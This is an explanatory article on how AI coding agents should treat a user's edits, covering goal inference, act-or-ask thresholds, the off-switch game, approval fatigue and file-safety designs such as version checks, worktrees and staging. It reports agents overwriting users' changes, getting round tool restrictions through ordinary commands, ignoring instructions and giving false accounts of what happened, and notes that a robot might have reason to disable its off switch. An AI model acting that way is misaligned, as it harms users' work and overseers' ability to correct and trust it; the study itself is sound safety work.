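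The new program's handling of backtracking is directly relevant to interpreting an undo. In another maze, the player turned back to fetch a second key, which suggested she wanted the blue gem. A standard program that allowed for random error in each step still rated the yellow gem as more likely, because it treated retracing steps as a fairly likely accident. The new program treated the move as a change of plan and switched to the blue gem, as human observers did. Across ten mazes, its judgements correlated with those of eight people at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the standard program.

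Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also tested their method on moves made by five real people, with no information about how those people planned. Three-quarters of the way through a game, its best guess of the player's goal was right 79% of the time in the maze, where random guessing would have been right 33% of the time. In a game where players stacked lettered blocks to spell one of five words, it was right 73% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

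Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents*, extended the program to cover three kinds of error. A person may temporarily confuse her goal with a similar one, plan badly (close to a mistake), or carry out a good plan wrongly (close to a slip). In their example, someone leaves home without her keys. An observer might think she took the first step by accident if she turns back right after it, but it looks more like a bad plan if she gets as far as the bus stop.

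In the maze, the extended program's judgements correlated at 0.87 with those of 18 people. The program did better than simpler versions when the player had planned badly, but programs that assumed only random errors did slightly better when the player had just taken a few false steps.

In the block game, one player spelled "paer". Observers realised the player meant "pear" as soon as all four letters were down, even though they were in the wrong order. An agent would have to make the same kind of inference to see that a developer who typed 900 wanted 90. But the observers had a list of five possible words, and "paer" matched only one of them. An agent has no such list of a developer's possible goals, and 900 seconds is a reasonable timeout for some programs.

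### Why behaviour alone can't settle it

All these methods begin with assumptions about how people act. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that no amount of observation can replace those assumptions.

They describe a person by two things, a reward function R, which says what she wants, and a *planner* p, which turns what she wants into actions. The planner includes all her biases and errors. An observer sees only the result, her policy π, which says what she does in each situation:

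p(R) = π

The observer has to work out both p and R from π. But for any policy and any reward function, there is a planner that connects them. Suppose the developer sets a timeout of 90 seconds whenever a server is slow and 30 whenever it is fast. All four of these accounts predict exactly the same edits:

| What she wants | How she turns it into edits |
|---|---|
| Timeouts that suit the server | She chooses the best option |
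| Timeouts that don't suit the server | She always chooses the worst option for her purpose |
| A timeout of 30 seconds everywhere | She makes a slip whenever the server is slow |
| Nothing at all | She writes 90 for slow servers and 30 for fast ones regardless |

Watching her for longer won't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows what she would do in every situation. But an assistant that believes the third account will change every 90 back to 30, while one that believes the second will try to help her by choosing timeouts that don't work.

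Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that simplicity doesn't pick out the right account, though the first may seem simple and the others contrived. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the account. The second account is the first with two minus signs added, one on what she wants and one on how she chooses, so it is hardly any longer. The fourth needs little more than a description of what she does. A realistic account has to describe human biases in detail, including how strong each one is and when it occurs, so it is probably longer than the fourth.

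This part of the argument is less certain than the proof that every reward function fits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, so the result holds only for languages that Armstrong and Mindermann consider reasonable. Their claim that a realistic account must be long is a conjecture, which they support with examples from psychology.

Their example of the problem is a hand of poker. Alice has such a strong hand that only one unlikely pair of cards would let Bob beat her, but he has been playing with great confidence. She calls his bet. She may want his money and have judged from the odds that she will win. Or she may want to charm him by losing and have judged from his confidence that she will lose. The call fits both explanations, even though she wants to win in one and lose in the other.

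### How much has to be assumed?

People judge one another's wishes and errors all the time and often agree, so they must share some assumptions that they did not get from observation alone. Armstrong and Mindermann call these *normative assumptions*, and still hope that a small set of them will be enough for a machine to infer the rest from data. They note that in practice we could probably find out what Alice wanted by watching her in other situations, such as when she knew Bob's cards, because we would already be making such assumptions.

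The research on goals gives this reply some support. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues assumed little more than that people try to reach a goal and plan a few steps ahead, and their program inferred real players' goals much better than chance. However, the games had only three or five possible goals. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that judgements about what is rational differ between cultures, and that one person's judgement may change with how the question is presented. Inferring everything a person values would need many more assumptions than inferring which gem a player wants.

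Telling a slip from a deliberate edit is closer to the gem problem. In the earlier calculation, we assumed that people usually repeat what they meant and seldom repeat a slip. If you swap those two probabilities, so that people repeat 90% of their slips and only 5% of their deliberate changes, the same second edit raises the chance of a slip from 10% to 67%. We reject this strange assumption because of what we already believe about people, not because anything in the file rules it out.

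A company could check the percentages by asking a sample of users, soon after an edit, whether they had meant to make it. Their answers are also behaviour, so Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to them too. The company would have to assume that most people remember what they were doing a minute earlier and have no reason to lie about changing a timeout.

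## When should an assistant act, ask or leave a change alone?

An assistant that has estimated the chance of a slip still has to decide what to do. A 60% chance might be high enough to justify fixing a typo in a chat message but far too low to justify overwriting a setting on a live server.

Eric Horvitz of Microsoft Research described a way for software to decide whether to act, ask or do nothing in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999). His example was LookOut, a program that worked alongside the email software Outlook. When the user opened a message, LookOut estimated the probability that she wanted to schedule something or see her calendar, then filled in an appointment, asked whether she wanted one, or did nothing. It had learned to estimate this probability from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to a calendar.

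Horvitz's rule is to choose the option with the highest *expected utility*, which is the value of each possible outcome multiplied by its probability and added up. If p is the probability that the user wants the action, then

expected utility of acting = p · u(act, wanted) + (1 − p) · u(act, unwanted)

The formulas for waiting and asking have the same form but use their own values. Each formula gives a straight line when plotted against p, so the best option changes only where two lines cross. Once a designer has calculated those crossing points, the program only has to compare p with them.

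### A worked example

Suppose an assistant may reverse a user's change, and let p be the probability that the change is a slip. Suppose also, with made-up figures, that the user loses 20 minutes if the assistant reverses a deliberate change, 5 minutes if it leaves a slip, and 1 minute if she has to answer a question.

| | Slip | Deliberate change | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse it | 0 | 20 | 20(1 − p) |
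| Leave it | 5 | 0 | 5p |
| Ask her | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If the assistant can't ask, it should reverse the change when 20(1 − p) is less than 5p, that is, when p is above 0.8. This threshold is the harm of a wrong reversal divided by the combined harm of both errors, or 20/25. Autocorrect picks the most probable word, which amounts to treating both errors as equally harmful and puts the threshold at 0.5.

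An assistant that can ask should leave the change alone when p is below 0.2, because the expected loss from leaving it, 5p minutes, is then less than the 1 minute a question takes. It should reverse the change when p is above 0.95, because the expected loss from reversing it, 20(1 − p) minutes, is then below 1. Between 0.2 and 0.95, it should ask. Asking saves the most time at p = 0.8, where leaving and reversing the change each have an expected loss of 4 minutes.

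Given these harms, an assistant whose only evidence is that one edit in ten is a slip should leave the developer's 90-second timeout alone. It would need much stronger evidence of a slip even to ask her about it.

### How the thresholds move

A wrong reversal does less harm when the user can easily undo it. If the assistant tells the developer what it did and she can restore her 90 with one click, a wrong reversal might take 2 minutes of her time instead of 20. The assistant should then reverse the change if the chance that it was a slip is above 50%, and ask if the chance is between 20% and 50%. If the reversal would destroy work that she can't recover, she might lose 200 minutes, and the assistant should ask before reversing unless it is at least 99.5% sure the change was a slip. Leaving a slip alone can also do permanent damage, so if her edit is about to delete a database, the assistant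 should ask even when the chance of a slip is small.

Repeated questions, by contrast, narrow the range in which the assistant should ask. If a question takes 2 minutes because it is the fifth that afternoon, the range shrinks to between 0.4 and 0.9. At 4 minutes the range disappears, and the assistant should go back to the single threshold of 0.8.

Horvitz points out that the harm done by unwanted help or a missing service depends on what the user is doing. The threshold for acting is higher when she is concentrating on something else, because unwanted help is then worse, and lower when she is in a hurry, because a missing service is then worse. LookOut came with default values for these harms, but users could change them or set the thresholds for asking and acting directly.

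The calculation assumes that the assistant knows how much time would be lost in each case, that its probabilities are accurate, and that the user answers correctly. An assistant that is 96% confident but right only 85% of the time will reverse changes it should ask about, losing an average of 3 minutes instead of 1.

### What a question costs

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) list three drawbacks of asking: it interrupts the user, it delays the work until she replies, and too many questions reduce her trust. They removed information from tasks that agents could otherwise complete, and let the agents question a simulated user. On programming tasks, GPT-5.2 asked in 81% of runs, and the share of tasks it solved in at least one of three attempts rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and solved no more tasks than before.

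Pu and colleagues also changed what they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 about the user. When they described her as sitting with the agent and waiting to answer, it asked 266 questions over 300 runs, and its average score rose by 25.6 percentage points. When they described her as very busy, it asked 124 questions and its score rose by 16.7 points, about two-thirds of the benefit from fewer than half the questions. It asked least often when she was busy and the missing detail didn't matter, which is consistent with Horvitz's rule.

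Choosing better questions can also reduce the burden. *Asking What Matters* (2026) describes a model trained to ask only questions that are relevant to the task and that the user can probably answer. It matched GPT-5's results with an average of 3.0 questions instead of 5.1. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that agents that decide for themselves whether to ask often miss necessary questions, while a method that asks whenever several draft programs behave differently produces many unnecessary ones.

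The value of an answer also depends on when it arrives. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave agents missing information at fixed points in a task. On one set of tasks, agents succeeded 40% of the time if they never received a missing detail about the goal, 78% if they received it a tenth of the way through, and 50% if they received it 30% of the way through. Receiving it 70% of the way through no longer helped. Information about which data to use stayed useful until about halfway. When the agents could choose when to ask, GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, and its first question came on average 43% of the way through. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23% of sessions, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Newer models have since replaced all three.

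*SWE-Clar* (2026) also supports asking questions early. Two models each built 100 pieces of software from incomplete requirements, once with all questions asked before coding and once with questions allowed throughout. For one model, 30 tasks succeeded only when it asked before coding, and seven only when it could ask throughout. For the other, the figures were 29 and three.

People, however, prefer interruptions at natural breaks. Kuo, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026), in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, gave 15 professional developers an assistant that made unprompted suggestions about code quality, and recorded 229 suggestions over five days. Developers engaged with 52% of those that came after they had committed a change, and dismissed 62% of those that came in the middle of a task, for example just after they had rejected an edit by the AI. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity,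 Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites recovery times after a badly timed interruption of 10 to 15 minutes for developers fixing bugs and 30 to 60 minutes for work on architecture or security. If recovery takes that long, the one minute in the worked example would be far too low.

The agent's need for an early answer therefore conflicts with the user's wish not to be interrupted. The agent should ask immediately if its next steps rely on the answer, and can otherwise wait. A progress bar works the same way with a timeout of 30 or 90 seconds, so an agent that doubts the 90-second value can leave it in place, finish the job and raise the matter in its final reply. But if the user has changed the format of a file the agent is about to write code for, the agent should ask straight away.

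These experiments mostly concern gaps in a user's instructions, not changes she has made. An agent can't ask about an edit before the user makes it, so the advice to ask all questions at the start has limited use here.

### When the user approves without reading

Asking is also no use if the user stops reading the questions. Coding agents commonly ask for permission before they run a command or change a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes how this leads to *approval fatigue*, where people stop paying close attention to what they approve. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* reported that users approved 97% of these requests.

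Most requests are probably harmless, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. A test by Anthropic gives stronger evidence. According to an account on the website Hyrax, people reviewing an agent's commands stopped only 143 of 1,053 dangerous ones, or 13.6%. They blocked about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. An automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since it used these results to justify replacing most manual approvals with the classifier. Still, the decline within a session is consistent with fatigue.

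Some users turn off approval requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 user reports and found that automatic approval contributed to 80 of them. Some of these users accepted the risk to avoid answering hundreds of requests per session. In 31 reports, the request showed a command but didn't make clear how it would affect the user's files.

The worked example can show how much careless approval matters. Suppose the assistant asks "Shall I restore the 30?" and the developer clicks yes without reading in a fraction q of cases. The expected cost of asking is then

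1 + q · 20(1 − p)

If q is 10%, the value of p above which the assistant should ask rises from 0.2 to 0.43. If q is above 75%, asking is never the best option. This is because a careless yes usually reverses a deliberate change when p is low.

The wording of the question can reduce this harm. If the assistant asks "Shall I keep your 90?", a careless yes leaves the change in place, with a harm of at most 5. With q at 50%, this version is worth asking when p is at least 0.4, compared with 0.73 for the first version.

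The developer may also read a question about her own edit more carefully than a request to run an obscure command. Hyrax reports that users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code showed them before it started work, but only 3% of its permission requests. People seem to read what an agent shows them when it is rare and they can understand it.

### A chosen error rate on Wikipedia

ClueBot NG, a program that reverts vandalism on Wikipedia, can't wait for an answer from the person whose edit it is judging. Vandalism is deliberate, so the bot has to separate harmful edits from good ones, whereas an assistant has to separate slips from deliberate changes. Both can err by undoing a change that should stay or leaving one that should be undone. Halfaker, Geiger and colleagues (2012) report in *The Rise and Decline of an Open Collaboration System* that the bot reverted more than 40,000 acts of vandalism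 a month, half of them within five seconds.

The bot scores each edit and reverts those above a threshold. Its operators set the threshold by choosing what share of good edits they are willing to revert by mistake. According to the bot's page on Wikipedia, that share is 0.1%, and the bot catches about 40% of vandalism at this setting. An earlier setting of 0.25% caught about 55%.

The operators' choice of the stricter setting implies that they consider a wrong revert worse than a missed act of vandalism. Suppose that 500 of every 10,000 edits, or 5%, are vandalism. At 0.25%, the bot catches 275 acts of vandalism and wrongly reverts about 24 of the 9,500 good edits. At 0.1%, it catches 200 and wrongly reverts about 10. The operators let through 75 more acts of vandalism to spare about 14 good edits, which makes sense if a wrong revert is more than five times as bad as a missed act of vandalism.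 They can accept this because human volunteers catch much of what the bot misses.

According to the documentation, the bot normally reverts the same person on the same page no more than once a day, so someone who restores her edit can usually keep it unless a human objects. This helps good-faith editors keep changes they meant to make, but it also lets persistent vandals restore theirs.

The limit helps only people who know about it. In *Bots/Requests for approval/ClueBot NG/Trial 2* (2010), Wikipedia's discussion of the bot's trial, an editor whose good edit the bot had reverted complained that the warning was harsh and didn't make clear that the editor could undo the revert. The editor also worried that trying again would make the bot more suspicious.

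### What happened to the newcomers

Halfaker and colleagues studied how reverts affected new editors, as part of explaining why Wikipedia began losing active editors in 2007. They and several volunteers judged the first edits of 100 newcomers from each half-year between 2001 and 2011, without seeing the dates. From 2006 on, the share of newcomers who were at least trying to help stayed at about 80%.

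However, between the first half of 2006 and the first half of 2007, the share of these good-faith newcomers who had an edit reverted in their first session rose from 6.1% to 18.2%. The share still editing at least two months later fell from 25.6% to 11.7%.

Automated tools seem to have made the effect of a revert worse. Among 1,708 good-faith newcomers, a revert in the first session was associated with about 40% lower odds of staying, after allowing for factors such as their number of edits and when they joined. If someone used a tool to make the revert, the odds were about a further 88% lower. That estimate was barely statistically significant (p = 0.047), and the true reduction could be anywhere from 3% to 99%. A sample of 100,000 newcomers, which included vandals, gave a more precise estimate of about 50%.

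Most of these tools showed suspicious edits to a volunteer, who could reject them with a click, rather than reverting edits on their own as bots do. The volunteers who used them also talked less to the people they reverted. Wikipedia encourages editors to discuss a revert on the article's talk page. In 2010, people who had reverted by hand replied to 56% of the newcomers who tried to discuss it, while users of Huggle, a tool designed for speed, replied to 7% on average. Another 918 newcomers tried to discuss a revert with a bot, although none of the major bots could reply.

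The study can't prove that the reverts drove people away, since newcomers with clumsy first edits may have been more likely both to be reverted and to lose interest. But the results suggest that a designer who counts only the time needed to restore an edit will underestimate the harm of a false correction, because some people will leave instead of restoring their edit.

### Why uncertainty gives a machine a reason to defer

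In Horvitz's account, a designer decides when the software should ask. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) examines when a machine that chooses its own actions would have a reason to let a person stop it.

The game has two players, a robot and a human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait for the human to decide whether to switch it off. Acting has a value U to her, which may be positive or negative, and switching off has a value of zero.

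The costs from the timeout example fit this game. Compared with leaving the change alone, restoring the 30 gains 5 if the change was a slip and loses 20 if it was deliberate:

| The robot's choice | Slip | Deliberate change | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restore the 30 at once | 5 | −20 | 5p − 20(1 − p) |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Announce the plan and wait | 5 | 0 | 5p |

If the developer always decides correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two choices, because she allows the change when it helps her and stops it when it doesn't. By waiting, the robot gains the smaller of 5p and 20(1 − p) over its next best choice. That is 4 when p is 0.8, but only 0.2 when p is 0.99, and nothing when the robot is certain. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a rational human, a robot that thinks U could be either positive or negative always does strictly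 better by waiting.

Waiting carries no penalty in their game. With a penalty of 1, waiting is worthwhile only when the gain is more than 1, which happens when p is between 0.2 and 0.95, the thresholds from the worked example.

The result depends on the robot treating the human's decision as information about what she wants. If it treats her decision as a random event, like lightning striking the switch, waiting never beats the better of the other two choices. The thermostat that heats against an open window has the same defect, because it doesn't treat the open window as information about what its user wants.

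People also make wrong decisions, which weakens the reason to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car shouldn't offer the child an off switch, because it has little uncertainty about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of its driving. In the timeout game, suppose the developer makes the wrong decision 10% of the time. Even if the delay does no harm, the robot should now wait only when p is between about 0.31 and 0.97. It should leave her change alone when p is lower and act without waiting for her when p is higher.

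A designer who tries to make a machine safer by making it more uncertain about what people want than the evidence warrants will make it less useful, because it will wait when it should act. The loss grows with the number of actions the machine can choose from. An overconfident machine acts too readily and is hard to correct.

The game covers a single decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information. If the robot could learn what the human wants another way, it might have a reason to disable the switch, find out, and then decide for itself. The theorem also describes a machine that calculates expected values. A language model may not work like that, so uncertainty alone may not make it ask.

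### The cost of always obeying

An assistant could avoid all these calculations by always doing what the user says. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, show that this can serve people who make mistakes less well. In their model, a person knows what she wants and repeatedly gives a robot orders, but sometimes gives the wrong one. An obedient robot can never do better than her orders. Another robot uses all her orders so far to estimate what she wants and takes the action that best fits the estimate.

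Suppose a developer sets timeouts for 40 servers. She gives the slow ones 90 seconds and the fast ones 30, but types 9 for one of the slow ones. An obedient assistant keeps the 9, but one that has learned her pattern from the other 39 servers can tell that she probably wanted 90.

Milli and colleagues prove that if the robot has a correct model of the person and makes the best possible use of her orders, it does at least as well on average as the obedient robot, and better whenever she is not perfectly rational. To do better, it must sometimes disobey, and as it learns, it ends up following only the orders that are right. If she makes more mistakes, the robot eventually gains more but takes longer to learn, because her orders are less reliable evidence of what she wants.

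The proof requires a correct model, which no real assistant has. Milli and colleagues simulated wrong models in a setting where the person's wishes depended on ten features of each action. The robot disobeyed too often when its model left out some of these features, and it could do worse than the obedient robot. When its model included irrelevant features, the robot obeyed more than it needed to but still did better than the obedient robot.

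If an assistant's model accounts for consistency between files and how quickly the program reports an error, but not the speed of the server, the assistant will see no reason for a developer to set a 90-second timeout. It will treat her best-informed edit as a mistake. Misjudging how often she makes errors does less harm, because one common method of estimating her wishes, which picks those that make her orders most likely, leads to the same actions whatever error rate the assistant assumes.

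That method also lets the robot detect a bad model. With a good model, it should almost always agree with a person's first order, since it has no other evidence about what she wants. Milli and colleagues therefore had the robot obey the first ten orders while it checked what share of them it would have followed if each had been the first. If that share was too low, it kept obeying. This robot did better than the original when its model was missing features and just as well when it wasn't.

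Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to follow orders, but for now should "err on the side of obedience". A coding assistant could use a version of their check by counting how many of a new user's first edits it would have reversed. If there are many, its model of what she wants is probably missing something, and it should leave her changes alone.

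## Which designs keep a user's changes safe?

An assistant that decides to keep the developer's 90-second timeout can still overwrite it by writing from an old copy of the file. Preventing this doesn't require judging what she meant, so the harness can do it by comparing the assistant's copy with the current file before each write.

### Checking the version before a write

When the agent reads a file, the harness stores an identifier for that version, such as the time it was last modified or a *hash*, a short code calculated from its contents. Before the agent writes to the file, the harness checks the identifier again and blocks the write if it has changed. Southbridge Research's *File Editing* sketches this check in a few lines of code that also block edits to files the agent has never read.

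In the timeout example, the check works like this:

| Step | Event | Version the agent last saw | Version on disk | Timeout on disk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent reads the file | A | A | 30 |
| 2 | The developer saves her change | A | B | 90 |
| 3 | The agent tries to save its old copy with a progress bar, and the harness refuses | A | B | 90 |
| 4 | The agent reads the file again | B | B | 90 |
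| 5 | The agent adds the progress bar and saves | C | C | 90 |

If the agent sends the same write again instead of rereading the file, the harness refuses again. That wastes time, but the 90 stays.

A file's modification time is quick to look up, but it can cause false alarms because it also changes when a program saves the file without altering the text. Other false alarms seem to come from bugs. nikiforovall.blog's *Fix* describes Claude Code reporting on Windows that a file "has been unexpectedly modified", and recommends telling Claude Code to use complete Windows paths. If that helps, the error probably came from how the harness handled file names rather than from anyone's edits.

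The file can also change between the check and the write, for example while the agent waits for the user to approve an edit. *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files* describes two checks. The first keeps Claude Code from showing the user a request that is already out of date. A check immediately before the write can catch a change the user makes while the request is on screen.

Anthropic's current documentation describes a more lenient rule for Claude Code's Edit tool, which replaces one passage with another. The tool can change a file that someone has modified since Claude Code last read it, as long as the passage to be replaced appears exactly once in the current text.

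This rule allows harmless edits, such as a progress bar added further down, but it can also allow edits that break the program. Suppose the developer has renamed `timeout` to `upload_timeout` at the top of the file, and the agent inserts a line further down that uses the old name. The new line leaves her rename intact but breaks the program. Claude Code tries to prevent this by noting in the result that the file contains other changes, so that Claude rereads it before making edits that depend on them.

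Claude Code also has a Write tool, which replaces a whole file. Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Haiku 4.5 and older models must read an existing file before overwriting it, but newer models can usually overwrite one they haven't read in that session. This relies more on the model's judgement, because it can overwrite a user's changes without having read them.

Version checks also have wider gaps. They don't detect edits that the developer has typed but not saved. They cover only the harness's own file tools, but most agents can also change files with ordinary commands. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that commands bypassed the restrictions on built-in tools in 77 of its 290 reports of agents misusing files. Version checks also don't stop an agent that reads the 90 and then replaces it with 30, because the agent has the latest version.

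### Notices and standing instructions

The agent may have planned its work around the old file by the time the harness refuses a write, but a notice can reach it earlier. When a file changes during a session, the harness can add the changed lines to the transcript, but it has limited room for them. According to *Claude Code Gets Smarter About File Changes It Couldn't Show You*, version 2.1.124 added a short notice for changes that don't fit. The notice states that the file has changed and includes an instruction to read it again if the model needs the current content.

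Notifying an agent of a user's edit corrects its outdated copy, but the agent can still undo the edit. Cursor's agent sometimes overwrites edits even after receiving a list of them, and telling agents about the user's edit didn't help them in SWE-Touch. Companies therefore add instructions on how to treat other people's changes.

The prompt in OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.3-Codex* includes the rule "NEVER revert existing changes you did not make unless explicitly requested". The rule was already in a copy dated 8 October 2025, git.halfakop.ru's *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md* (2025). It also appears in Tech Dev Notes' *gpt_5_codex_prompt.md*, from a much later test version of Codex CLI, 0.148.0-alpha.5.

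Prompts for newer models differ mainly in what the agent should do when it finds an unexpected change. *lha 1.0.2*, on docs.rs, contains the instructions that a program apparently derived from Codex gives to GPT-5.5. DeepSeek's guide to using its models in OpenAI's software, *Integrate with Codex*, reproduces what seems to be a later Codex prompt.

| Prompt | Who the agent should assume made the change | What it should do |
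|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.3-Codex | The user | Stop immediately and ask |
| The GPT-5.5 instructions in lha | The user, or a program that generates files | Work with the change, and ask only if it makes the task impossible |
| The prompt in DeepSeek's guide | The user, unless the agent knows otherwise | Preserve the change, and go to the user only if it can't work around it |

The first version could interrupt the user often, because running a program can create or alter files that nobody edited. It was also hard to reconcile with the same prompt's instruction not to end a turn with questions "unless truly blocked". The later versions resolve this by having the agent carry on. That suits the timeout example, since the progress bar works with either number, but it also makes the agent less likely to ask about an edit the user made by mistake.

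*Claude Code 2.0 System Prompt Changes* (2025) lists the Git rules that Anthropic added to Claude Code. Among them, the model must not run destructive Git commands unless the user requests them, and it must check who made a commit before amending it. These rules address an agent that restores an old commit to "clean up", but not one that retypes an old value, such as 30, during an ordinary edit.

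In Xu and Wu's experiment, one extra sentence of instruction stopped Codex CLI from rewriting existing code to match an outdated file. But models don't follow instructions reliably. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* attributes 56 of its 290 reports partly to instructions that the model didn't follow. In 38, the model ignored the instruction, and in 28, the harness had removed the instruction from the transcript while shortening a long session (some reports involve both). One agent said it gets "focused on solving the problem" and skips checking the rules, although a model's account of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause.

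An agent that follows instructions better would be more likely to obey a rule that protects the user's changes, but also more likely to obey an outdated rule. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in project files, and strongly recommends checking those files. If a team adds "never revert the user's changes" but leaves in "all timeouts are 30 seconds", the two rules conflict when a developer changes a timeout to 90 seconds.

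### Separate working copies

Another approach is to keep the agent out of the developer's files. Git can create a *worktree*, a second folder with its own copy of the project's files and the same recorded history. Claude Code has a tool that creates a worktree and moves the agent into it, and OpenAI's Codex app also supports worktrees. A reply in *Codex will overwrite any code changes it did not create* similarly recommends letting the agent work on its own branch and then propose its changes for review.

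Git later combines the two copies in a *three-way merge*, comparing each with the version they both started from:

| Version | Timeout | Progress bar |
|---|---|---|
| Common starting point | 30 | No |
| The developer's copy | 90 | No |
| The agent's copy | 30 | Yes |
| Merged result | 90 | Yes |

The agent's 30 matches the starting point, so Git treats the line as changed only by the developer and keeps her 90. Comparing only the two finished copies would show a 90 and a 30, but not which was new.

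If the agent had changed the timeout to 60 in its own copy, Git would report a conflict and leave the choice to whoever is merging, which may be the agent. One of the prompts that OpenAI suggests for GPT-6 encourages the model to create worktrees and resolve merge conflicts without asking. When the agent does the merging, the developer's edit is safe from accidental overwriting, but whether it survives depends on the agent's judgement.

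The merge also can't protect an edit that both copies started with. If the developer had already committed her 90 and the agent then changed it to 30 in its worktree, only the agent's copy would have changed that line, so Git would accept the 30.

A new worktree normally starts from a commit, so if she hadn't committed her 90, the agent would build the progress bar without it. Git blocks a merge that would overwrite uncommitted changes, so the 90 would survive, but she would have to commit it or set it aside before merging. A worktree is only a separate folder, so the agent can still reach the files in hers unless something else restricts its commands.

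### Merging keystroke by keystroke

Two people typing in the same online document need their changes merged as they work. Shared editors do this by treating each small insertion or deletion as an operation, sending it to everyone, and combining operations that happen at the same time.

Suppose the file contains only the line `timeout = 30`. Counting from zero, the 3 is character 10. The developer replaces character 10 with a 9. At the same moment, the agent inserts the line `import progress` above it, which adds 16 characters, including the line break. If the editor applied the agent's operation first and then hers as she sent it, character 10 would now be the "g" in "progress", and the file would read:

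```text
import pro9ress
timeout = 30
```

*Operational transformation* prevents this by adjusting each operation for the ones that came before it. The agent inserted 16 characters ahead of the developer's edit, so the editor moves her edit from character 10 to character 26, where the "3" is now.

A *conflict-free replicated data type*, or CRDT, gets the same result by giving each character a permanent identifier. Her operation then refers to that particular 3, even if it has moved. Copies of the document can receive simultaneous operations in different orders and still end up with the same text, so a CRDT doesn't need a central server to order them.

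With either method, an agent that contributes small operations won't accidentally erase her typing, but the merged text may be something nobody wanted. If she replaces the 3 with a 9 while the agent replaces it with a 6, a typical text CRDT deletes the 3 and keeps both new digits, giving a timeout of 960 or 690 seconds.

Merging also doesn't stop the agent from removing her work on purpose. If the agent reads the 90, deletes the 9 and types a 3, the software sends those operations to every copy, because it treats deletions and insertions as equally valid.

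Software that connects an agent to a shared document can also bring back the stale copy problem. Many agents produce a whole new file, which the software has to translate into operations. If the software compares that file with the current document, the agent's old 30 looks like a deliberate replacement of the 90. If it compares the file with the version the agent read, as a three-way merge does, the only difference is the progress bar.

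### Holding changes until the user has seen them

All these defences let an agent's deliberate changes reach the project. YoloFS, the file system presented in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, instead holds those changes back until the user accepts them. It sits between the agent and the computer's ordinary storage, so it covers changes made by any command the agent runs, not just those made through the harness's own file tools.

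YoloFS's first mechanism is *staging*. When the agent changes a file, YoloFS stores the new version separately and shows it to the agent as if it were the real one, leaving the original unchanged. At the end of the session, the user sees which files the agent added, modified, deleted or renamed, and can commit the changes, discard them or leave them for later. The agent can't commit its own changes.

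The second mechanism takes a *snapshot* after each command and shows the agent which files the command affected. If something looks wrong, the agent can return to an earlier snapshot. YoloFS keeps the abandoned versions, so the agent can restore them if going back was a mistake.

Some actions can't be undone, such as reading a password and sending it to someone. For these, YoloFS uses *progressive permission*, which pauses a command when it tries to open a file that the user's rules don't cover and asks her whether to allow it. She can allow or refuse access once, or make a rule for the future. The rule applies whichever command tries to open the file, so the agent can't get around it by switching commands.

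To test the first two mechanisms, the researchers designed 11 small projects in which a routine command did hidden damage. For example, a formatting script deleted documentation, and a packaging command deleted the source code. Claude Code on its own let the damage happen in ten of them. With YoloFS, it noticed and reversed the damage in eight, without any instruction to look for harmful changes. In the other three, it accepted the changes, but they remained staged, so the user could still reject them.

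Two of those three resemble the timeout example. In one, an installation script reset two settings files to default values, and Claude judged the result "safe and expected for a dependency installation". In the other, a repair program reset settings, and Claude took the changes for legitimate fixes. The agent was good at noticing missing files, but it has much less reason to suspect a setting that returns to a plausible default.

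The user would then have to notice the reset settings. The experiment had no human users, so it can't show how often people would notice them. Users may look more carefully at a single review at the end than at dozens of requests along the way, but a changed number is easy to miss in a long list.

A second experiment measured how often YoloFS interrupts people. It used 112 simple tasks, such as copying or deleting one file, with software that approved every request:

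| | Tasks completed correctly | Requests to the user per task |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code with YoloFS | 99% | 0.4 |
| Claude Code | 98% | 0.9 |
| Codex CLI | 100% | 0.4 |
| Copilot CLI | 96% | 1.3 |
| Gemini CLI | 75% | 2.2 |

YoloFS more than halved Claude Code's permission requests, mainly because it allows changes inside the project without asking. Codex CLI asked just as rarely without YoloFS, because it ran commands in a restricted environment and asked only when a command had to leave it. Each task was a single operation, so the results are weak evidence about long programming sessions. They also exclude the effort of the final review.

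Staging could also only delay an overwrite. When an agent first changes an existing file, YoloFS copies the file, and a later commit replaces the original with the agent's version. If the developer changes a value in the original to 90 in the meantime, the agent's copy still contains 30. The commit therefore needs its own version check, or a three-way merge, to keep her edit.

### Seeing, attributing and undoing a change

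A user can reject a reversal only if she sees it, and the agent's own summary is a poor way to show it to her. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* found that in 68% of the cases where reports described the agent's reaction, the agent carried on as if nothing had gone wrong. In another 11%, it gave a false account of what had happened. A list of differences produced by the harness or the file system doesn't depend on what the agent noticed or mentioned.

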